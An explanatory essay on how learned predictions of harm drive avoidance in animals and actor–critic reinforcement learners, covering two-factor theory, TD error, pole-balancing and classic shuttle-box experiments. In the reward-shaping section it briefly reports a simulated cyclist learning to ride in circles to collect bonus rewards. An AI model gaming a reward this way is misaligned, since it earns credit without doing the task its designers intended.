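# Learned predictions of harm as a value signal in animals and artificial agents

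## Pain, fear and the puzzle of avoidance

In avoidance learning, an animal learns to act before a harmful event and so prevent it. Psychologists took it up in the late 1930s to study uncontrollable fear and anxiety in the laboratory, according to *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2017). One account of it now comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science about programs that learn from numerical rewards and penalties. In this account, the animal learns to predict harm, and it learns what to do from changes in that prediction. The account also describes how some artificial agents learn.

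A common experiment uses a box with two compartments and a gap between them. The experimenter puts a rat on one side and switches on a light. Ten seconds later an electric current runs through the floor on that side, and the rat darts about until it happens to cross. Over further trials it crosses sooner after the shock begins. Eventually it crosses during the ten seconds before the shock is due, and the light goes out and no shock follows.

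The early crossings are easy to explain. The floor hurts the rat until it crosses, and the end of the pain reinforces the crossing, making the rat more likely to cross next time. But when the rat crosses before the floor starts to hurt, there is no pain to stop. Pain is also absent when the rat scratches its ear or sits in its home cage. In *Safety out of control*, Lloyd and Dayan (2016) call the absence of an aversive event "a ubiquitous condition" and ask how it could reinforce anything.

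The everyday explanation is that the rat crosses because the shock would otherwise come. Behaviourism, the dominant school of psychology when the question arose, rejected this explanation because it did not allow an event that had not yet occurred to cause behaviour (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015, *Avoidance learning*). Even without that rule, a theory still has to explain how expecting a shock leads the rat to cross, when it might as easily lead it to tremble.

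### Outcome, prediction and action

Pain, fear and avoidance are different things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from running them together.

Pain is an aversive outcome, meaning an event that a learner is built or trained to treat as bad, such as a shock for a rat or a negative number for a program. For animals, *Modeling Trait Anxiety* repeats the standard behavioural definition of an aversive stimulus as something an animal will work to escape or avoid. This definition can identify aversive stimuli, but using it to explain why animals avoid them would be circular. Church (1963), writing on punishment, found the procedure far easier to define than the noxious stimulus, and pointed out that one can sensibly ask whether a weak shock is aversive at all.

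Fear is a learned prediction of the outcome, together with the effects of that prediction on the body. It can produce different behaviour from pain, not just a weaker version of the same response. Lloyd and Dayan contrast the vigorous burst of activity that a shock produces with the freezing that a warning signal before the shock tends to produce. Whether the rat also feels afraid is a separate, disputed question. *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* attributes defensive behaviour to circuits that work nonconsciously and are separate from the circuits for conscious fear. Fanselow and Pennington (2017), in *A Return to the Psychiatric Dark Ages*, criticise a two-system view of this kind, which they associate with the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux. They defend an older view in which fear emerges from brain and behavioural systems that evolved for defence. The avoidance puzzle arises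 whoever is right, because it requires only a prediction that the light can evoke and that can rise and fall.

Avoidance prevents the outcome, whereas escape ends one already under way. Avoidance can be active, like the crossing, or passive, as when a rat stays out of a dark compartment where it once received a shock. Krypotos and colleagues cite studies in which diazepam and similar anti-anxiety drugs impair passive avoidance but leave escape intact, while drugs that provoke panic attacks make escape easier. These results suggest that animals handle a future threat differently from a present one, though they bear only indirectly on the rat in the box, because the maze designed to compare avoidance and escape uses open, elevated arms instead of shocks.

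Pain, fear and avoidance can each occur without the others. A rat feels pain at its first shock without having feared it. A rat that freezes when a light signals a coming shock is afraid but does not avoid the shock.

### Pavlovian and instrumental learning

In Pavlovian learning, an animal learns that one event predicts another, and the prediction comes to trigger a reaction. Pavlov's dogs heard a metronome before food and began to salivate at the sound. The food came whether they salivated or not. In instrumental learning, an animal learns to do something because of what follows. A rat that gets a food pellet only when it presses a lever learns to press more.

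Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning differ in whether the response changes the outcome, and early experimenters on avoidance missed the importance of this difference. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes how the American psychologist John Watson borrowed a set-up from Pavlov's rival Vladimir Bekhterev, after failing to obtain reliable salivary reflexes in people. A volunteer's hand rested on two electrodes. A bell rang two seconds before a mild shock, and lifting the finger broke the circuit. At first people lifted the finger when the shock came, but within a few trials they were lifting it at the bell. Watson counted this as a conditioned reflex, like salivation. But lifting the finger prevented the shock, whereas salivating had no effect on whether Pavlov's dogs were fed. The procedure contained both a Pavlovian relation, between bell and shock,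 and an instrumental one, between finger and shock, and the result alone could not show which of them caused people to lift the finger at the bell.

### Mowrer's two-factor theory

In 1947 the psychologist Orval Mowrer proposed that avoidance involves both Pavlovian and instrumental learning. In his two-factor theory, a rat first learns to fear a light that repeatedly precedes a shock, which is Pavlovian learning. The rat then does various things while afraid, and one of them, crossing to the other side of the box, takes it away from the light or turns the light off. The resulting drop in fear reinforces the crossing, which is instrumental learning.

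This account supplies the event missing from the puzzle, because a successful crossing reduces the rat's fear at the right moment. It also changes the description of the behaviour. On Mowrer's view, as Krypotos and colleagues report it, the rat is escaping from the light, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

Mowrer's theory fit the leading account of motivation at the time, in which Clark Hull held that animals repeat whatever reduces a drive, because fear could count as a drive. In a rival theory by Neal Miller, all reinforcement came from fear reduction. Mowrer proposed that animals learn the fear itself simply from the pairing of light and shock, and Krypotos and colleagues judge that this matched the data better. His theory also influenced therapists who treat patients by exposing them to the thing they fear. They have often kept patients there until the fear declines, reasoning that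 leaving at its peak would reinforce leaving, but patients who stopped while still afraid have improved about as much.

The theory's main difficulty is explaining why avoidance lasts. Every time the rat crosses early, it sees the light and gets no shock. Experimenters remove a learned fear in the same way, by presenting the signal repeatedly without the shock until the fear fades, a process psychologists call extinction. A rat that avoids well should therefore slowly lose its fear of the light, leaving less fear to drive the crossing and less relief to reinforce it. The rat should slow down, fail to cross, get another shock and start again. In many experiments, however, animals have kept responding long after the last shock, with little outward sign of fear.

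Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, from a textbook on learning, treats fear as "a central state or expectancy" rather than a visible reaction, so a rat that looks calm may still expect a shock. This explains why signs of fear can be missing, but it doesn't solve the extinction problem, because an expectancy should also fade when the light keeps coming on and no shock follows. To find out whether the theory holds, we need to say exactly how the expectancy changes and how that change affects the action.

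### Value, critic and actor

At each step in reinforcement learning, the learner is in some situation and receives a numerical reward, which is negative for an aversive outcome. The value of a situation is the total future reward that the learner predicts from there on, usually discounted so that distant rewards count for less than near ones. Lloyd and Dayan stress that, by this definition, a situation that tends to lead to bad situations must itself have a low value. A harmless light can therefore come to have a low value if a shock tends to follow it.

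One part of the learner, the critic, predicts value. Another, the actor, selects actions using a rule called the policy. The temporal-difference (TD) error connects them. It equals the reward just received plus the discounted new prediction, minus the old prediction. It is positive when things turn out better than predicted and negative when they turn out worse.

Suppose a woman cycles to work and cares only about not getting soaked. A soaking scores −10 and everything else 0, and the ride is short enough to ignore discounting. When she leaves home, the chance of a soaking is one in ten, so the value of her situation is −1. Then she sees a black cloud. On days like this she gets soaked eight times in ten, so the value falls to −8. No rain has fallen and the reward is 0, but the TD error is 0 + (−8) − (−1) = −7. She then turns into a covered arcade that runs most of the way to her office.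 The value rises back to −1, and the TD error is +7.

That +7 raises the critic's estimate for the black cloud, which was too low for a route that includes an arcade, and makes the actor more likely to choose the arcade under the next black cloud. Her reward has never been above zero, and even in the arcade her expected future reward is slightly negative, though higher than it was a moment ago. Lloyd and Dayan make the same distinction between a "better" state and a "good" one, which is central to the avoidance puzzle.

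For the rat, the light corresponds to the cloud and the far compartment to the arcade. When the rat crosses, the predicted value rises from very bad to nearly neutral, and this rise can reinforce the crossing even without a reward. Mowrer's drop in fear corresponds to this positive TD error. A rival theory holds that the crossing is reinforced by the arrival of a safety signal, a cue that predicts the absence of the shock, such as the sight of the other compartment. This also corresponds to a positive TD error, because leaving a place with a bad forecast and reaching one with a better forecast are the same change in value. *Absence of “Warm-Up” during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model*, a modelling study of rats prone to anxiety, describes actor–critic models as containing elements of both Mowrer's theory and later theories based on expectancy. In Mowrer's theory, the fear should then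 die out and the rat should stop crossing. Whether the critic's prediction of harm fades and the crossing stops in an actor–critic model depends on the equations that govern the actor and the critic.

### Three ways a prediction of harm can act

In the account so far, the prediction of harm trains the actor. It can also trigger a response directly or score an imagined plan, and any of the three can lead a rat to cross the box.

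When the prediction trains the actor, a change in value after an action makes that action more or less likely in future. The rat needs only a stored tendency to cross when the light is on, and need not have the shock in mind. Lloyd and Dayan class this as model-free learning, because the learner keeps no internal model of what leads to what. They note that such learning is relatively inflexible when circumstances change, which is why it has served as a model of habit.

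A prediction can also set off a Pavlovian response, such as freezing or withdrawal, whether or not the response helps. In the box, a rat that freezes at the light stays on the floor that is about to shock it. Lloyd and Dayan cite an experiment in which leashed squirrel monkeys tended to pull at the leash when shocked, even though pulling hastened the next shock. The monkeys apparently could not suppress the reaction. Because the shock itself drove the pulling, the experiment shows more about how hard innate defences are to suppress than about the effects of prediction. Krypotos and colleagues provide cleaner evidence. They showed people one shape that always came before a shock and another that never did, then removed the electrodes and measured reaction times in a symbolic approach and avoidance task. People were quicker to avoid the first shape and approach the second than to do the reverse.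 No response had ever prevented a shock, so instrumental learning could not have produced the bias, although a small difference in reaction time is much weaker avoidance than running across a box. Robert Bolles made the strongest claim, arguing that some avoidance needs no reinforcement because a predicted threat is enough to make an animal flee, freeze or fight.

Finally, a learner with a model of its surroundings can predict what would follow from each action and score the results by the harm it expects. A rat that predicts a shock if it stays and safety if it crosses will therefore cross. Lloyd and Dayan call this model-based control. An older theory by Martin Seligman and James Johnston, which Krypotos and colleagues review, similarly describes an animal that expects a shock if it stays and none if it crosses. This theory deals with Mowrer's difficulty, because a rat that always crosses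 never finds out that staying has become safe, so nothing corrects its expectation. The theory is weaker at explaining why some actions are much easier to learn than others. Rats learn to avoid a shock far more quickly by running than by moving their tails, whereas a pure planner should have no such preference.

Watching a rat cross does not reveal which of these processes is responsible, and they can operate together. Pavlovian reactions may even draw on predictions from a model of the world. Changing the outcome can distinguish planning from a trained actor. Lloyd and Dayan describe an experiment in which rats received the shock together with morphine or amphetamine, which dull pain, and afterwards made fewer avoidance responses. A stored tendency to respond would have persisted until new prediction errors weakened it. The rats' behaviour instead reflected the shock's new, less aversive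 value, which suggests that avoidance is under model-based control in at least some conditions.

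## How a critic's prediction of harm trains an actor

Whether we should expect a rat to stop crossing once its fear has gone depends on how the critic and the actor each learn. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) gave learning rules for both, in a computer program that learned to balance a pole.

The pole is hinged to the top of a cart that runs along a short, straight track. At each time step the program pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. It receives four measurements (the position and speed of the cart, and the angle and angular speed of the pole) but no description of the physics. The reward is 0 while the pole stays roughly upright and the cart stays on the track. If the pole tips too far or the cart reaches an end of the track, the reward is −1 and the trial is over. *Pole Balancing on a Real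 Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller* (Jervis and Fallside, 1992) reports a later test of the same controller on a physical pendulum and describes the balancing as a by-product of avoiding this penalty.

The failure signal may come dozens of steps after the push that made the pole's fall unavoidable, and many of the pushes in between may have been sensible attempts to prevent it. The program has to work out which pushes to change.

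### Learning with and without the critic

Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers had already worked on the problem with a program called BOXES, which has no critic. It divides the possible measurements into regions and stores one instruction for each, left or right. When a trial ends, BOXES records how long the trial lasted after the measurements fell in each region, and it keeps whichever instruction has led to longer survival (Politis and Licata, 1983, *Study on Extremizing Adaptive Systems and Applications to Synthetic Aperture Radars*). This works, but BOXES learns only when it fails, so it improves more slowly as it gets better and fails less often.

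Barto and colleagues kept the 162 regions and replaced the record-keeping with two simple elements modelled loosely on neurons. The "associative search element" chooses the pushes, and the "adaptive critic element" learns to predict failure. These are now called the actor and the critic, and Barto and colleagues used the modern names in the title of their retrospective, *Looking Back on the Actor-Critic Architecture*.

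Without its critic, an actor would be much like BOXES, receiving a signal only when the pole fell. The critic provides a signal at every step. If the cart and pole move from a region that often leads to failure into one that rarely does, the critic predicts less harm, and this change reinforces the last push even though the reward is still 0.

The actor and critic together learned much faster than BOXES. In a simulation by Barto's group, as Politis and Licata report it, BOXES lasted about 4,000 steps on average after some 100 trials, while the actor and critic passed 60,000 steps within 100 trials. Michie and Chambers got BOXES to 72,000 steps, but only after 600 trials. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the critic's effect, because BOXES also stores and revises its instructions differently from the actor.

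Politis and Licata wrote their own simulation of the actor and critic. In a typical run, it exceeded 10,000 steps without failure on the 28th trial, when they stopped it. However, after they corrected an error in the original program, the pole hit its limits within a single sampling interval and the controller could not learn, so they had lengthened the simulated pole from 0.25 metres to 10 metres to make it fall more slowly. Their result therefore supports the learning method but not the original step counts. A prediction of failure is useful only if there is still time to act on it. When they varied how often the controller could observe and act, it learned well at intervals of 0.025 and 0.05 seconds, slowly at 0.15 seconds and not at all at 0.2 seconds.

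### The equations

At each step the learner takes an action *a*, moves from a situation *s* to the next situation *s′*, and receives a reward *r*. The TD error, δ (delta), is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the critic's value for *s*. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much a future reward shrinks with each step of delay. The critic then corrects its value for the situation that the learner has just left:

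V(s) ← V(s) + α × δ

The actor adjusts its preference, H, for the action just taken:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + β × δ

The arrow means "becomes", and the learning rates α and β set the size of each correction. The actor usually takes the action with the highest preference, but some randomness makes it occasionally try the others.

The pole-balancer also keeps a fading trace of each region's recent use, because the push that matters is often several steps old. Each error changes the values and preferences of recently used regions in proportion to their traces. The actor's trace stores the product of its input (the region it was in) and its output (the push it made). *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) describes a similar product in the simplest form of Hebb's rule, an older idea in neuroscience, where the connection between two neurons strengthens in proportion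 to the product of their activity. The actor's rule keeps the product for a while and then multiplies it by the TD error, so a recently active connection grows stronger if things turn out better than predicted and weaker if they turn out worse.

An untrained actor drops the pole on every trial, so without discounting every region would have a value of −1, and the critic's values would not distinguish a steady pole from a toppling one. With a γ of 0.95, a region one step from failure has a value of −1. Ten steps earlier the value is about −0.6, and fifty steps earlier it is about −0.08. The critic's values therefore come to fall as failure gets closer, and the actor learns to push the cart in ways that lead to regions with higher values. Oliver Selfridge, working with Sutton and Barto on a later version of the task, reported that the system learned which regions were close to failure and came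 to avoid those as well.

The idea of correcting each prediction with the next one, without waiting for the outcome, predates the pole-balancer. Richard Sutton, who gave TD methods their general form in 1988, traced it to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959. For example, a forecaster might predict every day whether it will rain on Saturday. The conventional method waits until Saturday and then corrects all the week's forecasts together. A TD method corrects Monday's forecast on Tuesday, using Tuesday's forecast. The TD method needs less storage and spreads the computing over the week, and Sutton argued that it also learns faster and predicts better.

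### The box, worked through

The same equations apply to the rat. Let the shock be −1 and safety 0, with no discounting and both learning rates at 0.5. In each trial, the light comes on and the rat either stays and gets a shock or crosses and avoids it. The trial ends after that single step, so there is no further value to predict. The value of the light and the preference for crossing both start at 0.

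On the first trial the rat stays and gets a shock. The error is −1 + 0 − 0 = −1, and adding half of that to the light's value lowers it from 0 to −0.5. On the second trial the shock is partly expected, so the error is −1 + 0 − (−0.5) = −0.5, and the value falls to −0.75. On the third trial the rat happens to cross. The reward is 0, so the error is 0 + 0 − (−0.75) = +0.75.

| Trial | The rat | TD error | Value of the light afterwards | Preference for crossing afterwards |
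|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays, shock | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | stays, shock | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | crosses | +0.75 | −0.375 | +0.375 |
| 4 | crosses | +0.375 | −0.188 | +0.563 |
| 5 | crosses | +0.188 | −0.094 | +0.656 |
| Many more crossings | crosses | towards 0 | towards 0 | towards +0.75 |

Each crossing raises the light's value and the preference for crossing by the same amount, so the learner in effect converts its fear of the light into a tendency to cross. The light's value rises from −0.75 to 0 while the preference rises from 0 to +0.75. Both then stop changing because no error is left.

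The final strength of that tendency depends on how negative the light's value was before the first crossing. With a third shock beforehand, the value would have been −0.875, and the preference would have settled at +0.875. Each further shock would add less, since the value cannot fall below −1. The final strength also depends on the ratio of the actor's learning rate to the critic's. If the actor learned twice as fast, the preference would settle at +1.5 after the original two shocks.

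By the same rule, the shocks in the first two trials also lower the actor's preference for staying to −0.75, and the gap between the two preferences eventually reaches 1.5. Under a common choice rule, in which the odds grow exponentially with the gap, the rat crosses about four and a half times for every time it stays. While the shock is still connected, an occasional failure to cross strengthens the avoidance. Suppose the rat stays once when the light's value has returned to 0. The shock produces an error of −1, which lowers the preference for staying to −1.25 and the value of the light to −0.5. Later crossings can raise the preference for crossing to +1.25, which widens the gap to 2.5 and raises the odds of crossing to about twelve to one.

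### After the experimenter disconnects the shock

Suppose the experimenter disconnects the shock after many successful crossings, when the value of the light is practically 0. If the rat crosses when the light comes on, the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. If it stays, it gets no shock, and the error is again 0. Neither the critic nor the actor changes in either case, so the rat keeps crossing with the same probability as before, even though it has no fear of the light.

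An actor–critic learner needs the prediction of harm only while its preferences are changing, whereas the rat in Mowrer's theory must stay afraid to keep crossing. Once the preferences have formed, the actor selects actions from them directly, whatever value the critic currently assigns to the light. An error of zero means that events matched the prediction, so it leaves the actor's preferences unchanged and is not equivalent to an unrewarded response in Mowrer's theory.

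In 2010 the psychologist Tiago Maia defended Mowrer's two-factor theory by arguing that the actor–critic model closely resembles it and explains everything it explains in much the same way. The critic's learning corresponds to the theory's Pavlovian factor and the actor's to its instrumental factor. But only the model predicts that the avoidance response will persist once it succeeds, as experimenters have often found.

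The repair works, but with these equations alone, a thoroughly trained response would never fade. Any real fading has to come from something else, such as forgetting, random drift in the preferences or a change in how the animal perceives the situation. Computational models can accommodate fading too. *Using signals associated with safety in avoidance learning* models an experiment in which leaving out a signal between trials made avoidance fade faster in female rats but not in males, and it reproduces the sex differences by changing two parameters. Because the framework is flexible enough to fit both outcomes, either one supports it only modestly.

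The timing of the shock's removal allows a more specific test of the model in animals. Suppose the experimenter disconnects the shock straight after the first crossing, when the light still has a value of −0.375 and the preferences are +0.375 for crossing and −0.75 for staying. If the rat now stays, the expected shock doesn't arrive, and the error of +0.375 reinforces staying, just as a positive error reinforced crossing. If a closed door keeps the rat on that side for many trials, the value of the light rises to 0 and the preference for staying rises to −0.375. The preference for crossing doesn't change, because the rat never gets to cross. The gap between the preferences narrows from 1.125 to 0.75 but doesn't close. The model therefore predicts that blocking the response removes the fear more completely than it removes the tendency to avoid.

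### Safety and dopamine

In the worked example, safety is only the end of the trial, with a value of 0. It has a larger role in a TD model of avoidance published by Michael Moutoussis and colleagues in 2008. In their model, dopamine neurons signal outcomes that are better than expected, and in an avoidance task such outcomes typically come from reaching a safe state. An animal can therefore learn to avoid harm from dopamine, a signal usually associated with reward, because the change from −0.75 to 0 is better than expected, just as an unexpected pellet of food is.

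Their model also explains an odd result with drugs that block dopamine. Animals that receive shocks under such a drug do not learn to avoid them, but they start making the avoidance response once the experimenter removes both the drug and the shocks. This could happen if the drug lets the critic learn from negative errors but stops positive errors from training the actor. With the numbers from the box, two shocks under the drug lower the light's value to −0.75, while any crossing leaves the actor's preference at 0. The light keeps its value after the drug wears off, so the first crossing produces an error of +0.75. This error now trains the actor, and avoidance develops without another shock.

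An actor and a critic can describe how animals learn avoidance, but they are less successful at explaining why some animals avoid badly. Lloyd and Dayan (2019), in *Pavlovian-instrumental interactions in active avoidance*, modelled behaviour and dopamine signals in a task that mixed approach and avoidance. Purely instrumental learning could explain the animals that avoided the shock well. To explain the poor avoiders, the researchers had to add Pavlovian reactions that interfered with the right response.

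### Why an early signal need not change the goal

An actor trained on changes in a prediction could learn to seek good predictions instead of good outcomes. A result about reward shaping shows when this will not happen.

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards along the way so that a program learns faster. It can go wrong when the program finds a way to collect the extras without doing the task. In one well-known case, a simulated cyclist received a bonus for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it, and it learned to ride in circles. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a kind of extra reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every situation a number, Φ(s), called its potential. Each move then earns the extra reward

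F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A cyclist who circles back to the start now gains no extra reward, because moving away from the goal subtracts the reward that moving closer added. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding rewards of this form doesn't change which policy is best.

If the critic's value V serves as the potential, then r + F is the TD error. The proof is easiest to follow by adding up the errors over a whole trial:

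δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V(s₀)

Every value between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the actual total reward minus the value of the starting point, and the learner's later actions cannot change the starting point. This assumes that the values stay fixed during the trial and that the end of the trial has a value of 0.

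We can check this with the example of the woman cycling to work. She leaves home with a value of −1, and getting soaked gives a reward of −10. If she sees the black cloud, ignores the arcade and gets soaked, her errors are −7 at the cloud and −10 + 0 − (−8) = −2 in the rain, a total of −9. If she takes the arcade and stays dry, her errors are −7 at the cloud, +7 at the arcade and +1 on arrival, a total of +1. The totals differ by 10, the size of the penalty for getting soaked. The critic shifts most of the negative error from the rain to the cloud, but it doesn't change how much worse it is to get soaked than to stay dry.

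### How a wrong prediction misleads the actor

The proof holds for any fixed potential, even a badly wrong one, but it compares totals over whole trials. The critic's accuracy does matter for an actor that learns from each error as it arrives.

When the critic's values are exact for the current policy, the average TD error after an action equals the difference between that action's expected total reward and the policy's average from the same situation. This gives the actor a correct training signal at every step. A mistake in V(s), the value of the situation the learner is leaving, has a limited effect because it shifts the TD errors for all available actions by the same amount. If the light's value were −0.2 instead of −0.75, crossing would produce a TD error of +0.2 and staying would produce −0.8, so crossing would still be better by 1. A mistake in V(s′), the value of the situation the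 learner enters, is more serious because different actions lead to different situations, so it can change which action appears better.

Suppose the critic values the light at −0.75, and the rat runs to a corner on the dangerous side where it has never been shocked. The critic has learned nothing about the corner, so the corner's value is 0. The move produces an error of +0.75, as large as the one for a real escape, and the actor's preference for running to the corner rises. The shock then arrives with an error of −1. The errors over the whole trial add up to −0.25, the same as for staying put and getting the shock, so the total is correct even though the first error strengthened a bad move. Eligibility traces reduce this problem by passing some of the later −1 back to the earlier move. After a few more shocks, the critic also learns that the corner is dangerous, and running there no longer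 produces a positive error.

The mistake can last if the critic's input represents the corner and the far compartment in the same way. Both places then get the same value, and more experience cannot make that value right for both. The problem is subtler in large neural networks, where correcting the prediction for one situation also changes the predictions for situations that the network represents similarly.

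Bootstrapping means correcting one estimate with another. *Being Actor-Critic*, a set of lecture slides, follows the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto in reserving the term "actor–critic" for learners that bootstrap. This definition excludes programs that learn a value for each situation but use it only as a baseline, which they subtract from the total reward they later received. According to the passage that the slides quote, only bootstrapping introduces bias and makes the final result depend on how well the critic can represent the true values. The box shows this difference, since an error in V(s) does little harm there but an error in V(s′) can reverse what the actor learns.

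Even a critic that can represent every situation may predict harm poorly where it lacks experience. Politis and Licata found that their pole-balancer had entered only 78 of its 162 regions by the time it reached 10,000 steps, and that it kept returning to a few of them. Its values for the other 84 were still 0. In a task with only penalties, 0 is the highest possible value, so regions the learner knows nothing about look perfectly safe. This can be useful early on, when it encourages the learner to try new things. But it also means that a critic's low estimate of harm may reflect either long safe experience or none at all, and it is impossible to tell which from the estimate alone.

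### Total harm or the next harm

All these equations define value as a sum of future rewards. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on models of learning in the brain, doubts that the brain calculates such a sum.

He starts with a simple circuit that predicts what some signal will be a fraction of a second later. For most of that time the brain has no independent evidence about whether things are going well or badly, so it accepts the circuit's own output and uses it as the standard for the circuit's previous output. Now and then, innate circuitry detects something definite, such as pain or warmth, and overrides the prediction with what Byrnes calls "ground truth". He describes this as a switch between the prediction and the ground truth. The usual TD rule, by contrast, adds the reward to the next prediction. Without discounting, the two kinds of error are:

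- Summation: δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)
- Switch: δ = V(s′) − V(s) when there is no ground truth, and δ = G − V(s) when a ground truth G arrives

A summation learner comes to predict the total of all future rewards, while a switch learner comes to predict only the next ground truth, however long it takes to arrive.

Byrnes's main example is a stubbed toe. Sometimes the toe hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but he doesn't regard the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he wouldn't remember which one he'd had. If each second of pain counts as −1, summation gives −20 and −40, while the switch gives −1 for both. He connects this with the peak–end rule, people's tendency to judge a past experience by its most intense moment and its last one.

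The example is suggestive but not conclusive, because discounting alone can nearly remove the difference. If each second of delay reduces the weight of pain by a tenth, the 20-second pain adds up to about −8.8 and the 40-second pain to about −9.9, which is only 12 per cent worse. Memory of a pain may also differ from the value that guided behaviour at the time. Byrnes thinks the switch is probably closer to the truth than the other rule, though not exactly right, and that the choice between them makes little difference to his larger account of the brain.

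In many tasks the two rules give identical results. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, received a single reward at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the sum of future rewards equaled the next reward. The box similarly gives at most one shock per trial, so switching rules wouldn't change any number in the table. Maia's argument about persistence therefore doesn't depend on which rule the brain uses.

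The two rules can give different results when nothing changes. Byrnes retells a story from the psychiatrist David Burns, who was afraid of heights as a schoolboy. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for more than ten minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished and did not return. On Byrnes's reading, the predictor's output stayed the same because it was being compared with itself, until an innate circuit overrode the alarm and gave the predictor an error to learn from. In a summation learner with discounting, the prediction of harm should instead shrink gradually. If the value is −0.75 and the next step's value is multiplied by 0.95, an uneventful step produces an error of about +0.04. Without discounting, that learner's prediction of harm would also persist, since each prediction would match the next. Byrnes admits that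 his reading is speculation built on speculation, and one man's memory is weak evidence for either rule.

A better test would use several shocks. Suppose one light always comes before a single shock, and another comes before three equal shocks in a row. Without discounting, a summation learner should give the lights values of −1 and −3 and work much harder to avoid the second light. A switch learner should give both a value of −1. The series allows another test if the animal can tell how many shocks remain. For a summation learner, the value should rise after every shock, from −3 to −2 to −1 to 0, because less harm lies ahead, while for a switch learner it should stay at −1 until the last shock has passed.

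Steep discounting could make a summation learner look like a switch learner in both tests, but the experimenter can limit this effect by putting the shocks close together. An animal that avoids a shock ten seconds away can hardly be ignoring one half a second away. A summation learner whose reward depends on its own predictions would be harder to rule out. Byrnes points out that with such a reward either rule can imitate the other, so the experiment could rule out summation only if we assume that each shock counts for a fixed amount.

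## Avoidance experiments with animals

Most of the classic avoidance experiments came before the actor–critic model, so at best the model explains results researchers already had. In its favour, Barto's group built it to balance a pole, not to fit data from rats or dogs.

### Ending the signal or preventing the shock

In the two-compartment shuttle box from the earlier examples, a timely crossing both ends the warning signal and prevents the shock. Kamin (1956), in *The effects of termination of the CS and avoidance of the US*, separated these effects with four groups of rats. For the first group, crossing did both. For the second, it ended the signal but didn't prevent the shock. For the third, it prevented the shock but didn't end the signal. For the control group, it did neither. The first group made the most timely crossings, the control group made the fewest, and the other two groups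 were in between.

Mowrer's two-factor theory can explain only part of these results. According to the course notes *Psy 342 Learning & Memory*, the theory predicts that rats should learn to avoid shock only to the extent that responding ends the signal. Rats that could prevent the shock but not end the signal should therefore have learned little, but they crossed more than the controls.

The actor–critic model predicts Kamin's ordering if the actor keeps a fading trace of its recent actions. Suppose the signal already has a value of −0.75. A normal crossing immediately produces an error of +0.75. If crossing prevents the shock but leaves the signal on, that error comes some seconds later, when the signal stops without a shock. By then the trace of the crossing has partly faded, so the actor learns less from it. In 1957 Kamin kept the signal on for up to ten seconds after a successful crossing,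 and the rats avoided less the longer it stayed on.

When crossing ends the signal but the shock still comes, the model predicts that crossings will increase and then decline. The first crossings produce a gain of +0.75 when the signal stops. But the critic soon learns that silence straight after a crossing is followed by a shock, and the gain disappears. A group's average over all of training could hide this pattern.

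### Jumping on after the last shock

In 1953 Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump over a barrier between two compartments. A change in the lighting gave the dogs ten seconds' warning of a very strong shock, and most dogs needed only a few shocks before they began to jump in time. With Kamin, they then disconnected the shock and ran 200 more trials. The dogs went on jumping and tended to jump faster as the trials went by.

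The rat in the worked example also keeps learning after its last shock, because its preference for crossing grows as its fear fades. If a stronger preference means a quicker jump, the model explains why dogs could speed up without any more shocks. It also predicts that they will stop speeding up once their fear is gone.

Solomon and Wynne proposed a different explanation for the persistence. They suggested that a dog that jumps quickly leaves before it has time to become afraid, so its fear of the signal is never tested and doesn't fade. They also thought that very intense fear might never fade completely. On their account, a well-trained dog retains its fear of the signal, whereas on the actor–critic account it has lost most of that fear. Krypotos and colleagues describe a result from Solomon's laboratory that favours the actor–critic account. Dogs that had learned to jump at a buzzer still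 jumped after the experimenters had repeatedly presented the buzzer without shock, which normally reduces fear.

In 1963, Kamin, Brimer and Black measured how much rats feared a warning signal after learning to avoid the shock that followed it. They first taught the rats to press a lever for food, because a frightened rat stops pressing. The rats then learned to avoid shocks in a separate shuttle box, with each group training until its rats had made 1, 3, 9 or 27 avoidance responses in a row. When the experimenters later presented the warning signal at the food lever, it interrupted pressing less in the rats that had made 27 avoidances in a row than in rats with less training. The rats with the most training were therefore less afraid of the signal, though still somewhat afraid.

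The model predicts this gradual decline. If each crossing removes a tenth of the critic's error, 3 crossings leave 73 per cent of the original fear, 9 leave 39 per cent and 27 leave 6 per cent, while the preference for crossing keeps rising. The result is harder to explain with two-factor theory, because the fear that supposedly drives crossing falls as crossing becomes more reliable.

A later experiment, by Starr and Mineka in 1977, is harder to explain with the model. They paired each avoiding rat with a partner that received the same signals and shocks but could not affect them. A critic that receives only the signal and the shock as input should learn the same values in both animals, but fear of the signal declined with long training only in the rats that had control. When the experimenters gave the partners an extra cue each time the avoiding rat responded, the partners' fear declined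 too. The critic's input must therefore include something besides the signal, and a cue that follows the response seems to be enough.

### Avoidance without a warning signal

Also in 1953, Murray Sidman removed the warning signal. In a typical version of his procedure, a rat gets a brief shock every 5 seconds until it presses a lever, and each press postpones the next shock to 20 seconds after the press. Rats learn to press often enough to avoid most of the shocks. Two-factor theory, as Mowrer first stated it, requires a signal that the rat fears and escapes from, but Sidman's procedure has no such signal.

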